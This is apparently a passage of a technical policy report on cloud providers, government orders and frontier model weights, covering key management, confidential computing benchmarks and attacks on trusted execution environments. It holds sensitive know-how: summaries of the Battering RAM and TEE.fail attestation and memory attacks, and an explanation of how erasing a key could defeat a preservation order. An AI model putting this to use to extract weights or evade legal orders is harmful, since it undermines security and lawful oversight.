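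These safeguards protect well against a hacker or a rogue employee. They are weaker against a government order, because the order binds the company, which can tell all the necessary people to approve a change through the proper procedure. The best formal evidence on the system's security has the same limit. *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) proves that a malicious insider can't learn the top-level keys with which AWS encrypts its customers' root keys, even if the insider can tamper with messages inside the system and add HSMs of their own. A computer checked the whole proof, which is about 15,000 lines long. But the proof assumes that every group of operators large enough to authorise a change includes at least one who follows the rules. If Amazon decided to comply with an order, this assumption might fail, since the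 honest operators would be following instructions too. The proof also covers only the top-level keys, not the front-end servers' decisions about when to use a customer's root key.

Cloud contracts commonly promise that the provider won't look at or disclose a customer's data, but they also commonly allow disclosures that the law requires.

An outsider can check some of this. Anyone can read the HSM's certificate, its security policy and the proof, and AWS's customers can download the auditors' reports. But a customer can't check which software the front-end servers are running on a particular day. The log of key use would be the natural place to look for an unauthorised decryption, but AWS runs that log too.

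AWS narrows the gap with CloudHSM, which lets a customer rent its own HSM in an AWS data center and control it with credentials independent of AWS's. If the developer's programs talk to that HSM directly, AWS's servers can't sign commands on the developer's behalf. The protection is weaker if the developer connects the HSM to KMS so that AWS's storage services can use it, because the HSM then processes requests that KMS relays.

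A provider that hosts a root key can very probably decrypt the data it protects, regardless of the policy, though the provider might have to change its software and get many employees to cooperate. Whether a court could demand that much is a separate legal question. Simpler cases have already come up. For example, Microsoft gave US investigators recovery keys it had stored for users of BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows.

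### What keeps working after someone disables the root key

Disabling a root key blocks new requests to use it almost immediately, but any data key already in use keeps working.

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted virtual disk. When a customer attaches the disk to a rented machine, AWS has KMS decrypt the disk's data key and loads that key into Nitro, the server hardware that encrypts everything going to and from the disk. Nitro keeps the data key until the customer detaches the disk, so the machine can continue reading and writing even if the customer disables the root key in the meantime. Once the disk is detached, the next attempt to attach it fails, because KMS can no longer use the root key to decrypt the data key.

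Disabling a root key doesn't seal the disks of running machines, because the data keys are still in the provider's hardware. A developer that disables its key on hearing of an order would also have to detach those disks. If a government had the provider disable the key to halt a training run, the run would continue until it next needed a file from storage or a restarted machine, so stopping the machines would be quicker.

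Object storage has a shorter lag. If the customer has turned on bucket keys, an option that reduces requests to KMS, AWS's service can cache data keys for a few minutes. That is long enough to copy a model's weights over a fast link, but the cache would only help someone who already had inside access to the storage service.

The fastest way for a developer with an external key to block its use is to switch off the developer's own proxy, which AWS calls "effectively a kill switch you control". New requests then fail immediately. The developer can also disconnect the external key store from within AWS. This makes all the store's keys unusable and can be reversed later, but it takes about five minutes, according to AWS's *Disconnect an external key store*. AWS must also accept the request, which it might not do if it had already locked the account.

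None of these steps affects weights that are already in the memory of a running chip.

### AWS's warnings about external keys

AWS offers external keys but advises most customers not to use them. According to its documentation, the extra work and greater risk of outages will outweigh the "perceived security benefits" for most workloads. When the service launched, an AWS product manager compared using it to "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". In the 2025 talk, Lee advised using external keys "ideally never", unless a customer or regulator insisted.

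When the developer keeps its key outside AWS, every file operation can come to depend on equipment the developer runs. If the developer's key manager or proxy goes down, or typically takes longer than 250 milliseconds to answer, KMS requests fail, and the developer can't save or load files that depend on them or start machines with encrypted disks. If the developer permanently loses the external key, neither it nor AWS can recover any of the data encrypted under that key.

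This is a serious risk for a training run. Without caching, saving the example checkpoint would take 14,000 requests to the external key manager. AWS recommends a round trip of no more than 35 milliseconds, and at that speed 14,000 requests in sequence would take a little over eight minutes. In practice the storage service would send many at once, and caching would reduce their number, but the key manager would still have to handle bursts like this all day. An outage would stop checkpoints from being saved, though the chips could keep computing. On a large cluster, where something fails every few hours, a long outage could mean losing a lot of work.

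Lee also argued that customers can get the main benefit, the power to withdraw a key from AWS, more cheaply by importing a key and deleting it when the need arises. AWS's documentation similarly suggests importing a key with a very short expiry time. This is sensible advice for a company that trusts AWS and wants a quick way to cut off its own data. It helps much less if a developer is worried about an order to AWS, because AWS has a working copy of the imported key until it is deleted, and AWS carries out the deletion. With an external key, the developer can see and refuse each decryption request.

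The warnings seem sound, although AWS has a commercial interest in keeping customers on its own key service. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* describes the same trade-off between reliability and control over data, and advises customers to build enough spare capacity into their key managers to survive failures. A frontier developer can presumably afford that. It might reasonably keep external keys for a small number of finished models and use something simpler for the thousands of checkpoints it will soon delete.

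### Destroying a key that a preservation order depends on

A preservation order to the provider covers encrypted files. If nobody has kept an unencrypted copy of the data keys or the weights, destroying the root key makes every copy of those files permanently unreadable, including any the provider made to comply. The 14 TB would still be on the provider's disks, and its hash would still match, but it would be unusable as a model. A developer could therefore defeat an order that covered only the files by erasing a 32-byte key.

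How quickly it could do this depends on where the key is:

| Root key | Can the developer destroy it? | Waiting period on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | No | None applies |
| Customer-managed | Yes | 7 to 30 days, and the developer can cancel |
| Imported | Yes, by deleting both AWS's copy and its own | None |
| External | Yes, in its own key manager | None |
| Client-side, developer's own key | Yes | None |

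The waiting period before a customer-managed key is deleted is meant to protect customers from their own mistakes. On AWS it lasts 30 days by default, customers can shorten it to as little as seven, and the deletion can happen up to 24 hours later than scheduled. Nobody can use the key while it is pending deletion. A developer that scheduled a deletion on the day of an order would make its files unreadable immediately, but the government would have at least a week to get the deletion cancelled. It could probably do so through AWS alone, because AWS can restore access to keys.

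Azure's delay is less dependable for this purpose. Key Vault keeps a deleted key recoverable for 7 to 90 days, but an authorised user can permanently erase it sooner unless the customer has turned on purge protection.

AWS's *Delete imported key material* recommends deleting an imported key as a way to halt its use quickly but temporarily, since the customer can upload the same key again. AWS can't tell a temporary halt from permanent destruction, because it can't see whether the customer still has its own copy of the key.

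The provider can also destroy access to the files. With an imported or external key, AWS keeps a record that links the key to the files encrypted under it, and it ties each piece of ciphertext to data unique to that record. If someone schedules the record for deletion and the waiting period ends, the files become unrecoverable even though the developer still has the key. AWS states that it never deletes a key unless someone explicitly schedules the deletion. But a government that wanted the provider's copies destroyed could order AWS to schedule it, and this would work without the developer's help.

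A government that wants to preserve a model also has to guard against losing access to the keys by accident. When a customer closes its AWS account, its keys become inaccessible. A provider that responded to a suspension order by closing the developer's account could therefore leave no one able to decrypt the files it was preserving. An order should require the provider to keep the files, and also to keep the account, keys and key records intact and block any request to delete them.

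Where the provider hosts the root key, such an order to the provider may be enough. The provider can remove the developer's permission to delete the key before the developer finds out. With an external key or client-side encryption, the provider can't block the key's deletion, so the order must also bind whoever holds the key. That may be the developer or a contractor that runs its key manager, possibly in another country. The order should also cover backups. AWS warns that backups of a CloudHSM cluster can still contain a key after its deletion, and other key managers may well keep backups of their own. Such a backup could allow a preserved model to be decrypted even after the developer thought it had destroyed the key.

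A key holder has to learn of an order to obey it, and one who means to resist can then erase the key in seconds. Courts can punish the holder afterwards but can't restore the key. One person may be able to erase it alone unless the developer has already split the key among several holders. If the provider stops the machines first, the developer will notice and can also erase the key. The government's best chance is to serve the provider and the key holder at the same moment, or to seize the key manager before stopping any machines.

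## Confidential computing: keeping a running model hidden from its host

A developer that withholds its root key from the provider still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, usually on the provider's machines. Confidential computing runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to keep the provider's software from reading the decrypted weights.

### Confidential virtual machines

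Cloud customers mostly rent virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but can share the same physical server. The provider runs them with a program called a hypervisor, which can read and change the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. An engineer who controls the hypervisor could therefore copy a model's weights while the model is answering users.

A confidential virtual machine has memory that the hypervisor can't read. The processor creates a temporary key when the machine starts and uses it to encrypt everything the machine writes to its private memory. It never shares the key with the host (the physical server and the provider's software on it). Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

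A large AI model needs protection on the GPUs as well as the CPU, because the GPUs do most of the arithmetic and have their own memory. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), this mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, which prepares the GPU and sends it work.

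### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed a system for running models in this way, with the decryption key in a separate key service. Combined with the start-up procedure that Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The provider switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU loads only firmware (its built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed, and it blocks the host from its protected memory.
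2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine from an image, a file containing the machine's software, that the developer has approved. The processor computes a hash of this software, called a measurement.
3. NVIDIA's driver, running in the virtual machine, agrees on secret session keys with the GPU. The GPU returns a signed attestation of its firmware and settings, which the virtual machine checks before giving it any work.
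4. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the key service an attestation containing the measurement and the public key, along with the GPU's attestation.
5. The key service verifies the signatures and compares the measurements with the developer's policy. If they match, it encrypts the data key with the public key and sends it back.
6. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them in its protected memory. It then encrypts them again with a session key and passes them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own protected memory.

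All these messages pass through the provider's network and host software. The provider can record the encrypted data key in step 5 but can't decrypt it without the private key from step 4, which exists only inside the TEE.

The GPU's signature in step 3 depends on a secret that NVIDIA fuses into each chip at manufacture. Gu and colleagues traced the checks on an H100. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and uses an NVIDIA online service to check that they are all still valid. It then compares the hashes in the GPU's 64-entry report with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.

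The provider therefore has much less influence over the key than over one in its own key service, where it can change the software that applies the developer's policy. With attestation, changing the virtual machine's software changes the measurement, and the developer's key service then does not send the key.

That only helps if the key service is outside the provider's control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for it. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key service, but they warn that someone who took over the developer's administrator account could get the weights "with a simple policy edit". Their warning is about hackers, but a provider acting under an order would probably find it at least as easy.

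The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps in another cloud. It then has to secure the connection and build software that checks attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company that owns the model similarly writes the release policy, and a separate key-release authority applies it. NVIDIA warns that confidential computing gives no protection if that authority's administrator is compromised.

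The last option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret the two highest security levels in a report by the research organisation RAND as requiring this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key service may have to run continuously and keep its keys in memory. If the provider cut the power and nobody had a backup, the keys would be lost and the files encrypted with them could not be decrypted. An order to stop the machines and preserve the model could therefore destroy the model.

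Attestation also shows only which software is running, not whether it is safe. If the approved program has a bug that leaks weights, it will still pass attestation. The developer needs to audit the code and confirm that the finished program matches it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program separately and checks that the results are identical. Without this check, a provider that built the image could add a function that copies the weights out.

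### NVIDIA's confidential modes

Data moves between a server's processor and its GPUs over a connection called PCIe, which the provider could tap or redirect. In confidential mode, the sender encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both sides and the host can read. The receiver copies it out and decrypts it. The encryption also lets the receiver detect when someone has altered a message or resent an old one.

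Gu and colleagues tested how much the host could still see on an H100. They read all 4.2 million locations in the range through which a host normally controls the GPU. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most of them mean. The researchers also found unencrypted details about the commands the processor sent to the GPU, and timing differences that could reveal the size of a transfer.

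None of these leaks gave the researchers a model's weights. However, they couldn't assess the route that ordinary GPU programs use to transfer data, because NVIDIA keeps much of the relevant software closed. Their test machine also supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, and a large model needs several.

GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, a much faster connection than PCIe, and chips called NVSwitches route the traffic. How NVIDIA protects these links depends on the generation:

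| Mode | GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | NVLink traffic | Who controls the switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Not used | Not applicable |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Not encrypted | The customer's virtual machine has all four to itself |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted | The provider |

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives one customer a whole group of eight GPUs and their switches, so no other customer's machine shares the NVLink connections between them. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. NVIDIA dropped NVLink encryption in this mode to improve performance, so someone with physical access might be able to tap the links.

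Blackwell lets customers share the switches. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight B300s, a later Blackwell model. A host program called Fabric Manager divides the server's GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. When two customers ran confidential workloads side by side with two GPUs each, each customer saw only its own GPUs.

A customer can check its GPUs in this arrangement, but not Fabric Manager or the routing tables Fabric Manager loads into the switches. Yin and Wang call this a remaining gap in attestation. A provider under orders could change the routes without altering the customer's attestation. The encryption on NVLink should keep the provider from reading misdirected traffic, so the gap is probably more useful for disrupting a job than for copying the weights.

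NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, extends the protected area from a server to a rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 system has 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a single security domain that includes the links between them. NVIDIA also offers Confidential Bare-Metal for AI developers that want to run dedicated machines themselves, without a hypervisor from the infrastructure provider. The provider would then have less of its own software on the machine but would still supply the electricity.

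### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Published descriptions disagree on whether confidential mode extends memory encryption to the GPU's own memory. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, write that it does. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that the hardware controls access to this memory but leaves its contents unencrypted. Yin and Wang, citing Gu and colleagues, say the same.

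NVIDIA's documentation supports the second view for its large data center GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU decrypts data on its way into protected memory and then processes it. They also mention keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may have caused some of the confusion.

NVIDIA's release notes (2025) describe the confidential modes for Hopper, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell card, in nearly the same words. But they state only for the RTX PRO 6000 that the card encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The H100 and B200 have their memory in the same package as the GPU, which makes that memory much harder to tap from outside.

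The H100 and B200 almost certainly keep the weights unencrypted in their memory, behind a hardware barrier that blocks the host, while the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts them. The evidence is weaker for the B200 because it rests partly on what NVIDIA left out. Either design stops a provider that works only through software from reading the weights, so the difference matters mainly if someone attacks the chip physically.

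### Other accelerators and AWS's Nitro design

Developers also train and run models on non-NVIDIA chips. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 writes that Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and that TPUs don't yet support confidential computing.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator. One is to build the protection into the chip, as NVIDIA did. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can get the key, so the server's processor passes along encrypted weights it can't read and doesn't need a TEE of its own. NVIDIA's procedure above uses two TEEs because the virtual machine decrypts the weights before the GPU receives them.

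The other way is to attach an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the processor. The hardware or hypervisor can let only the TEE communicate with the accelerator. Alternatively, the designer can treat the entire virtual machine as the TEE, which then automatically includes any accelerator assigned to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this approach "is not airtight" because data travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. They also want the accelerator to encrypt its memory and switch off its debugging features.

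Amazon designed AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software that run its virtual machines, so that its operators have no access to what customers are running. It promises this in its service terms, and an outside party has checked the design. Customers can also create Nitro Enclaves, sealed environments that communicate only through a channel to the machine that hosts them, and can set AWS's key service to release a key only to an approved enclave.

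Amazon designs the Nitro hardware, writes its software and signs its attestations. An order served on Amazon would therefore bind the same company that maintains the protection, which is also the weakness of AWS's key service. An audit can confirm that operators have no means of access today, but not that Amazon could never build one. On a server with Intel and NVIDIA chips, those companies sign the attestations, so Amazon couldn't produce a false one alone.

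Even if Amazon has no way into a customer's machine, it still runs the control plane, which can switch that machine off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest restricting staff access to the control plane as well, though a provider could hardly run a cloud if none of its staff could switch off a machine.

### What the host can still do

NVIDIA divides the work so that nobody has to trust the machines' operator with unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of running memory. But the operator "stays trusted for availability". It can power the machine off, block its network connection or refuse to start it, and NVIDIA states that confidential computing doesn't defend against this. The threat models of Gu and colleagues and of C8s also exclude such attacks.

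Of the six demands, confidential computing therefore mostly affects reading the weights, which the provider can no longer copy from a running machine's memory.

It also closes some less obvious routes into that memory. Data center servers have a small management computer that lets technicians control them remotely, even when the main operating system isn't working. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that in confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs block this computer from reaching customer data and give it only basic information about the card's health. The GPUs also turn off a standard debugging connection and the counters engineers use to measure performance, since these could reveal what a program is doing.

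To restart a stopped model, the provider has to start the machine and let it reach the key service, and the key service has to release the key. Either can therefore keep the model offline. If an ordinary hosted model's key is in the provider's own key service, the provider could probably restart it alone.

A developer that wanted to use this veto would have to change its key service. A service that releases keys automatically checks what software is running, but not necessarily who started it or why. A provider that kept the approved image and the encrypted weights could start the model again after suspending the developer, and the key service would send the key. The provider still couldn't read the weights, but it might have a working model on its machines, depending on whose requests the approved software accepts. To prevent an automatic restart, the developer could follow a suggestion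 from Pattern Labs and Anthropic for especially risky models, which is to keep the key service offline and connect it only when a machine needs to load the weights.

### What happens to the live state

If the provider stops a confidential virtual machine without warning, any data the machine hasn't saved are lost. When the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, the hardware destroys the temporary keys that protected the machine's memory, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Gu and colleagues describe a GPU reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the protected memory before anything outside the GPU can see it again.

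This matters little for a model that is serving users. The weights don't change while it runs, so the developer can reload them from storage, and users lose only the answers in progress. A training run restarts from its last checkpoint, as it would on ordinary machines.

Before stopping an ordinary virtual machine, a provider can copy its memory to a file, called a snapshot, and later read the file or restart the machine from it. A snapshot of a confidential virtual machine contains only ciphertext, because the hypervisor can copy the pages of memory but never has the key. Asad and colleagues list memory snapshots among the attacks that confidential computing prevents.

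The provider almost certainly can't restore such a snapshot by itself either. The key that encrypted the pages no longer exists after a shutdown. If the provider put old pages back into a running machine, the processor would detect that they weren't the data the machine last wrote. The snapshot would also lack the weights and optimizer state in the GPUs' protected memory, which the host can't copy.

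A snapshot of the machine's disk is more useful. If the developer encrypted the disk with a key it still has, a new confidential virtual machine can pass attestation, receive that key and continue from whatever the old machine saved. So a government that wants to preserve the latest state of a training run needs the developer to save a checkpoint before the provider stops the machines.

The provider could in principle pause a confidential virtual machine instead, by giving it no more processor time while leaving the power on. Its memory and keys would stay in place, but neither the provider nor the customer could use the model. The pause would tie up expensive hardware and last only until the first power cut. A training job spread over many servers would probably also fail once the paused machines stopped responding to the rest.

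### What it costs to run a model this way

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own computation. Yin and Wang timed a B300 on the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work and found that it ran 0.2% slower in confidential mode. Copying data to the GPU slowed much more, from 55 GB/s to 11 GB/s for a single program. How much confidential mode slows a model therefore depends on how often its software moves data or sends the GPU commands.

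*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of two small models, run for Mozilla on one rented H100 in Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a server with eight B200s. The table compares total output in tokens per second with confidential mode off and on. In the latency column, "first token" is the wait before an answer begins, and "per token" is the average time for each later token.

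| Benchmark | GPUs | Model | Tokens per second, off → on | Loss | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 1,459 → 1,239 | 15% | First token 22% slower |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 994 → 820 | 17% | First token 28% slower |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 4,522 → 3,550 | 21% | Per token 23.6 → 31.1 ms |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Same model, one setting changed | 4,522 → 4,104 | 9% | Per token 23.6 → 26.9 ms |
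| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 11,137 → 6,805 | 39% | Per token 5.5 → 8.3 ms |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | 2,458 → 2,420 | 1.5% | Not reported for this test |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | 2,586 → 2,493 | 3.6% | Not reported for this test |

(Wang and colleagues give the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the lower, confidential figure. The table divides by normal speed throughout.)

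The losses range from 1.5% to 39%, and most of the spread comes from software. Popular programs for serving models save time by copying the last result out of the GPU while they prepare the next step. In confidential mode, the copying can't overlap with other work, so the GPU waits. Yin and Wang recovered more than half of their loss by turning off the overlap feature. Asad and Grunseid instead moved the copying to a separate worker. With this and other changes, the loss on a 72-billion-parameter model fell below 1% in most tests on one GPU.

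Confidential mode also adds a fixed delay to each command sent to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A common serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the extra delay of roughly 12 microseconds per command added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Grouping the commands into one package removes most of this delay.

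With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink causes a slowdown that software can't remove. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10% to 18% in most of Asad and Grunseid's tests. The GPUs exchange more data at once when reading a prompt than at each step of writing the answer, so the slowdown is greatest for short answers. The eight-GPU system lost 14% of its performance with 256-token answers, but about 3% with 2,048-token answers in repeated runs.

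Starting a model can also take much longer. With default software, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter model, onto a B300 in confidential mode. They cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for the encrypted connection. Neither benchmark includes the time for attestation and key release, which a developer would need to know to plan a restart after a suspension.

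Yin and Wang, and Asad and Grunseid, work for companies that build confidential-computing products, so they have a reason to want to find small performance losses. But they also published the large losses they found, and NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of normal performance, based on tests with Qwen 3.5, fits their results with tuned software. Many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. A large developer with engineers to tune its software should probably expect to lose a few percent of performance when serving a model from one server, and more if its users mostly want short answers to long prompts.

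### Training across thousands of GPUs

Training in confidential mode works on one server. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200 GPUs, and each step took 13% longer (15.8 seconds instead of 13.95). A model of about 43 billion parameters with a different design took 11% longer. The slowdown came entirely from encrypted communication between the GPUs. When they trained the first model with 8-bit numbers, which speeds up the arithmetic but not this communication, the slowdown rose to 24%.

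If the 13% slowdown held at larger scale, the 54-day Llama 3 run would have taken 61 days. A frontier developer might accept that. But the Llama run used 16,000 GPUs, or 2,000 eight-GPU servers, and none of the three benchmarks tested more than one server.

Connecting the servers is the main problem. In a normal training cluster, a feature called GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read data directly from a GPU's memory and send them to a GPU in another server. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid found it still blocked in June 2026. The data therefore have to go through the processor in each server, crossing the slow encrypted connection between processor and GPU at both ends.

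None of these studies measured how much this would slow a large run. By Yin and Wang's figures, the connection between processor and GPU runs at about a fifth of its normal speed for a single program, and at around two thirds when many programs run at once. The slowdown would depend on how much of the communication a developer could overlap with computation, and it could easily be much larger than 13%.

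Newer hardware may remove this obstacle. The TDISP industry standard lets a confidential virtual machine bring a GPU or network card into its protected area, so data no longer has to pass through the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid expect this to restore direct transfers between servers once both the GPU and the network card support it, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet do so. Rubin's 72-GPU domain would also keep more of the traffic on fast links, but a 16,000-GPU run would still need more than 220 racks of that size, with ordinary network connections between them.

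The run would also depend on key release, because each replacement server would have to pass attestation before receiving the weights. If the key service were offline for long, the run could stop after the next server failure.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training outside the scope of their design. They note that if a developer trains a model outside a TEE, the finished weights exist unencrypted before the developer prepares them for confidential use. They suggest either training inside a TEE or securing the training machines as well as possible and destroying the unencrypted copy afterwards. The second option is the realistic one for a frontier model at present, but it means that a provider hosting the training could copy the weights from ordinary memory at any point in a long run. Confidential computing on the servers that later run the finished model would have no effect on that copy.

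## Whether a provider with physical control could still extract the weights

A provider would have to break the hardware's protections to read the weights of a model that runs only in confidential mode. It is well placed to try, because it owns the servers and employs the people who repair them.

### The provider's two roles

Chip makers design TEEs to resist attacks by the provider's software, but not physical attacks by its technicians. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD assumes whoever operates the hypervisor may attack the customer in any way software allows, but whoever houses the running machine won't tamper with it. In most clouds the same company does both, so a customer who doesn't trust the provider's software must still trust the provider not to tamper with the machine.

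Intel (2026) similarly rates its memory encryption as protecting confidentiality fully against software attacks but only partially against physical ones. The encryption protects against someone who sees the encrypted memory once, such as a thief who removes it from a stopped server, but not against someone who can watch the memory change while the server runs.

This division is reasonable if the threat is a hacker or a dishonest employee. Large providers guard their buildings well, and a provider caught tampering with customers' machines would lose business. But a government could order the company that guards the machine to open it. Goodin (2025) wrote in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that it was unclear whether governments could compel cloud companies to attack their own TEEs.

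Customers may not realise that the chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Goodin found that NVIDIA had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic had said that TEEs include protections against physical attacks.

### The 2025 attacks

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who can see the traffic between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes work out a secret from them. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption, but it covered only a few hundred megabytes. Servers may need to encrypt a terabyte or more, and varying the encryption would slow them down considerably.

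Two research teams exploited this in the autumn of 2025 with small devices placed between the processor and the memory. KU Leuven researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended such attacks to DDR5, the current generation of server memory.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |
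| Equipment cost | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Limited access to the motherboard | Access to the hardware and control of the host's operating system |
| What the researchers obtained | Protected data from memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

(SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program, not a whole virtual machine.)

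Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, so these prices were surprising. Needing control of the operating system is a real obstacle for an intruder, but a provider already has that control. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes three minutes. KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and that attackers could reach the hardware through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance.

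Chuang and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's confidential mode without breaking into the GPU. NVIDIA relies on the processor's TEE to protect the virtual machine that uses the GPU, and the GPU's attestation isn't tied to a particular virtual machine. With a stolen Intel key, they could sign false attestations for the processor. They then presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Their software passed both checks while running without any protection.

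Both teams extracted short secrets rather than copying a large model out of memory. But a short secret could be enough for a provider that already stores the encrypted weights and lacks only a 32-byte data key. The provider could try to capture that key from the memory of a confidential virtual machine, or use a false attestation to get the developer's key service to send it. The weights in an H100's memory, which is inside the GPU's package, would be harder to reach this way.

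Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirms that the attack affects several generations of Xeon processors and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same answer and added that data centers have other layers of security. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk. The provider runs those controls, so none of these answers helps a developer whose provider has been ordered to extract the weights.

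### Fixes and later attacks

Existing processors probably can't be fixed. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, a patch to a processor's built-in instructions. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in cost. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

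AMD and Intel offer partial defenses. AMD's firmware now checks at startup whether two memory addresses lead to the same place, a trick used in a 2024 attack, and includes the result in the attestation. But the Battering RAM device behaves normally at startup and begins redirecting memory later, according to its inventors' website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Intel offers an integrity mode on some processors that detects altered memory. Intel rates it as giving partial protection against physical tampering and none against someone who puts old data back. It also isn't designed to stop TEE.fail, which extracts secrets by observing memory traffic.

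Researchers have since found ways for a malicious host to break AMD's protection through its software. A team at ETH Zurich reported one attack, Fabricked, to AMD in August 2025. It let the host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestations, and AMD published its security guidance in April 2026, according to Uko at Tom's Hardware. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes another attack, *Staleus*, which lets a malicious hypervisor read and write inside a confidential virtual machine that has passed attestation.

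Flaws like these may be more useful to a provider under orders than a device on the motherboard, because the provider wouldn't need to open a server. They are also easier to fix. A key service can refuse to release keys to machines with outdated firmware, because an attestation includes the firmware's version. That doesn't help while only a few people know about a flaw and no patch exists.

A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted memory. AMD later added a feature that hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but a device between the processor and the memory can still read the encrypted data.

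Google reviewed the central piece of Intel's TDX software in 2025 and found several vulnerabilities, all of which Intel has since fixed. Google advised customers to judge for themselves whether a confidential environment is trustworthy enough for their work.

### Could a provider under orders get the weights?

Suppose that a government orders a provider to obtain a model that runs only on attested machines, with a key service the provider doesn't control. The 2025 attacks suggest that the provider could succeed if four things were true:

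1. It has physical access to suitable servers.
2. It can prepare a server before the protected workload starts.
3. The developer's key service accepts that server, or a false attestation in its place.
4. The model keeps running, or restarts, for long enough after the preparation.

*Physical access* is the easiest condition to meet. The provider owns the servers, and the equipment costs less than a single server part. The developer usually couldn't tell that it was happening. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users can't verify where a server is. A developer that installed its own servers in a locked and monitored room would be better protected, but most cloud customers don't do this. The provider would also need skilled technicians who were willing to do the work and keep it secret.

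Fitting a device to a server's memory takes time, because the provider has to take the server out of service. A provider ordered to extract weights from a server already running the model couldn't simply open it, since cutting the power would erase the decrypted weights. But the provider decides which server the customer gets next, so it could fit the device to a replacement in advance. Servers in a large cluster fail often, so the switch needn't arouse suspicion.

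TEE.fail makes preparation easier still because, according to Goodin, the attacker doesn't have to reconnect the device after the first successful use. A provider could therefore take an attestation key from a server the developer never used, long before the government acted against the developer.

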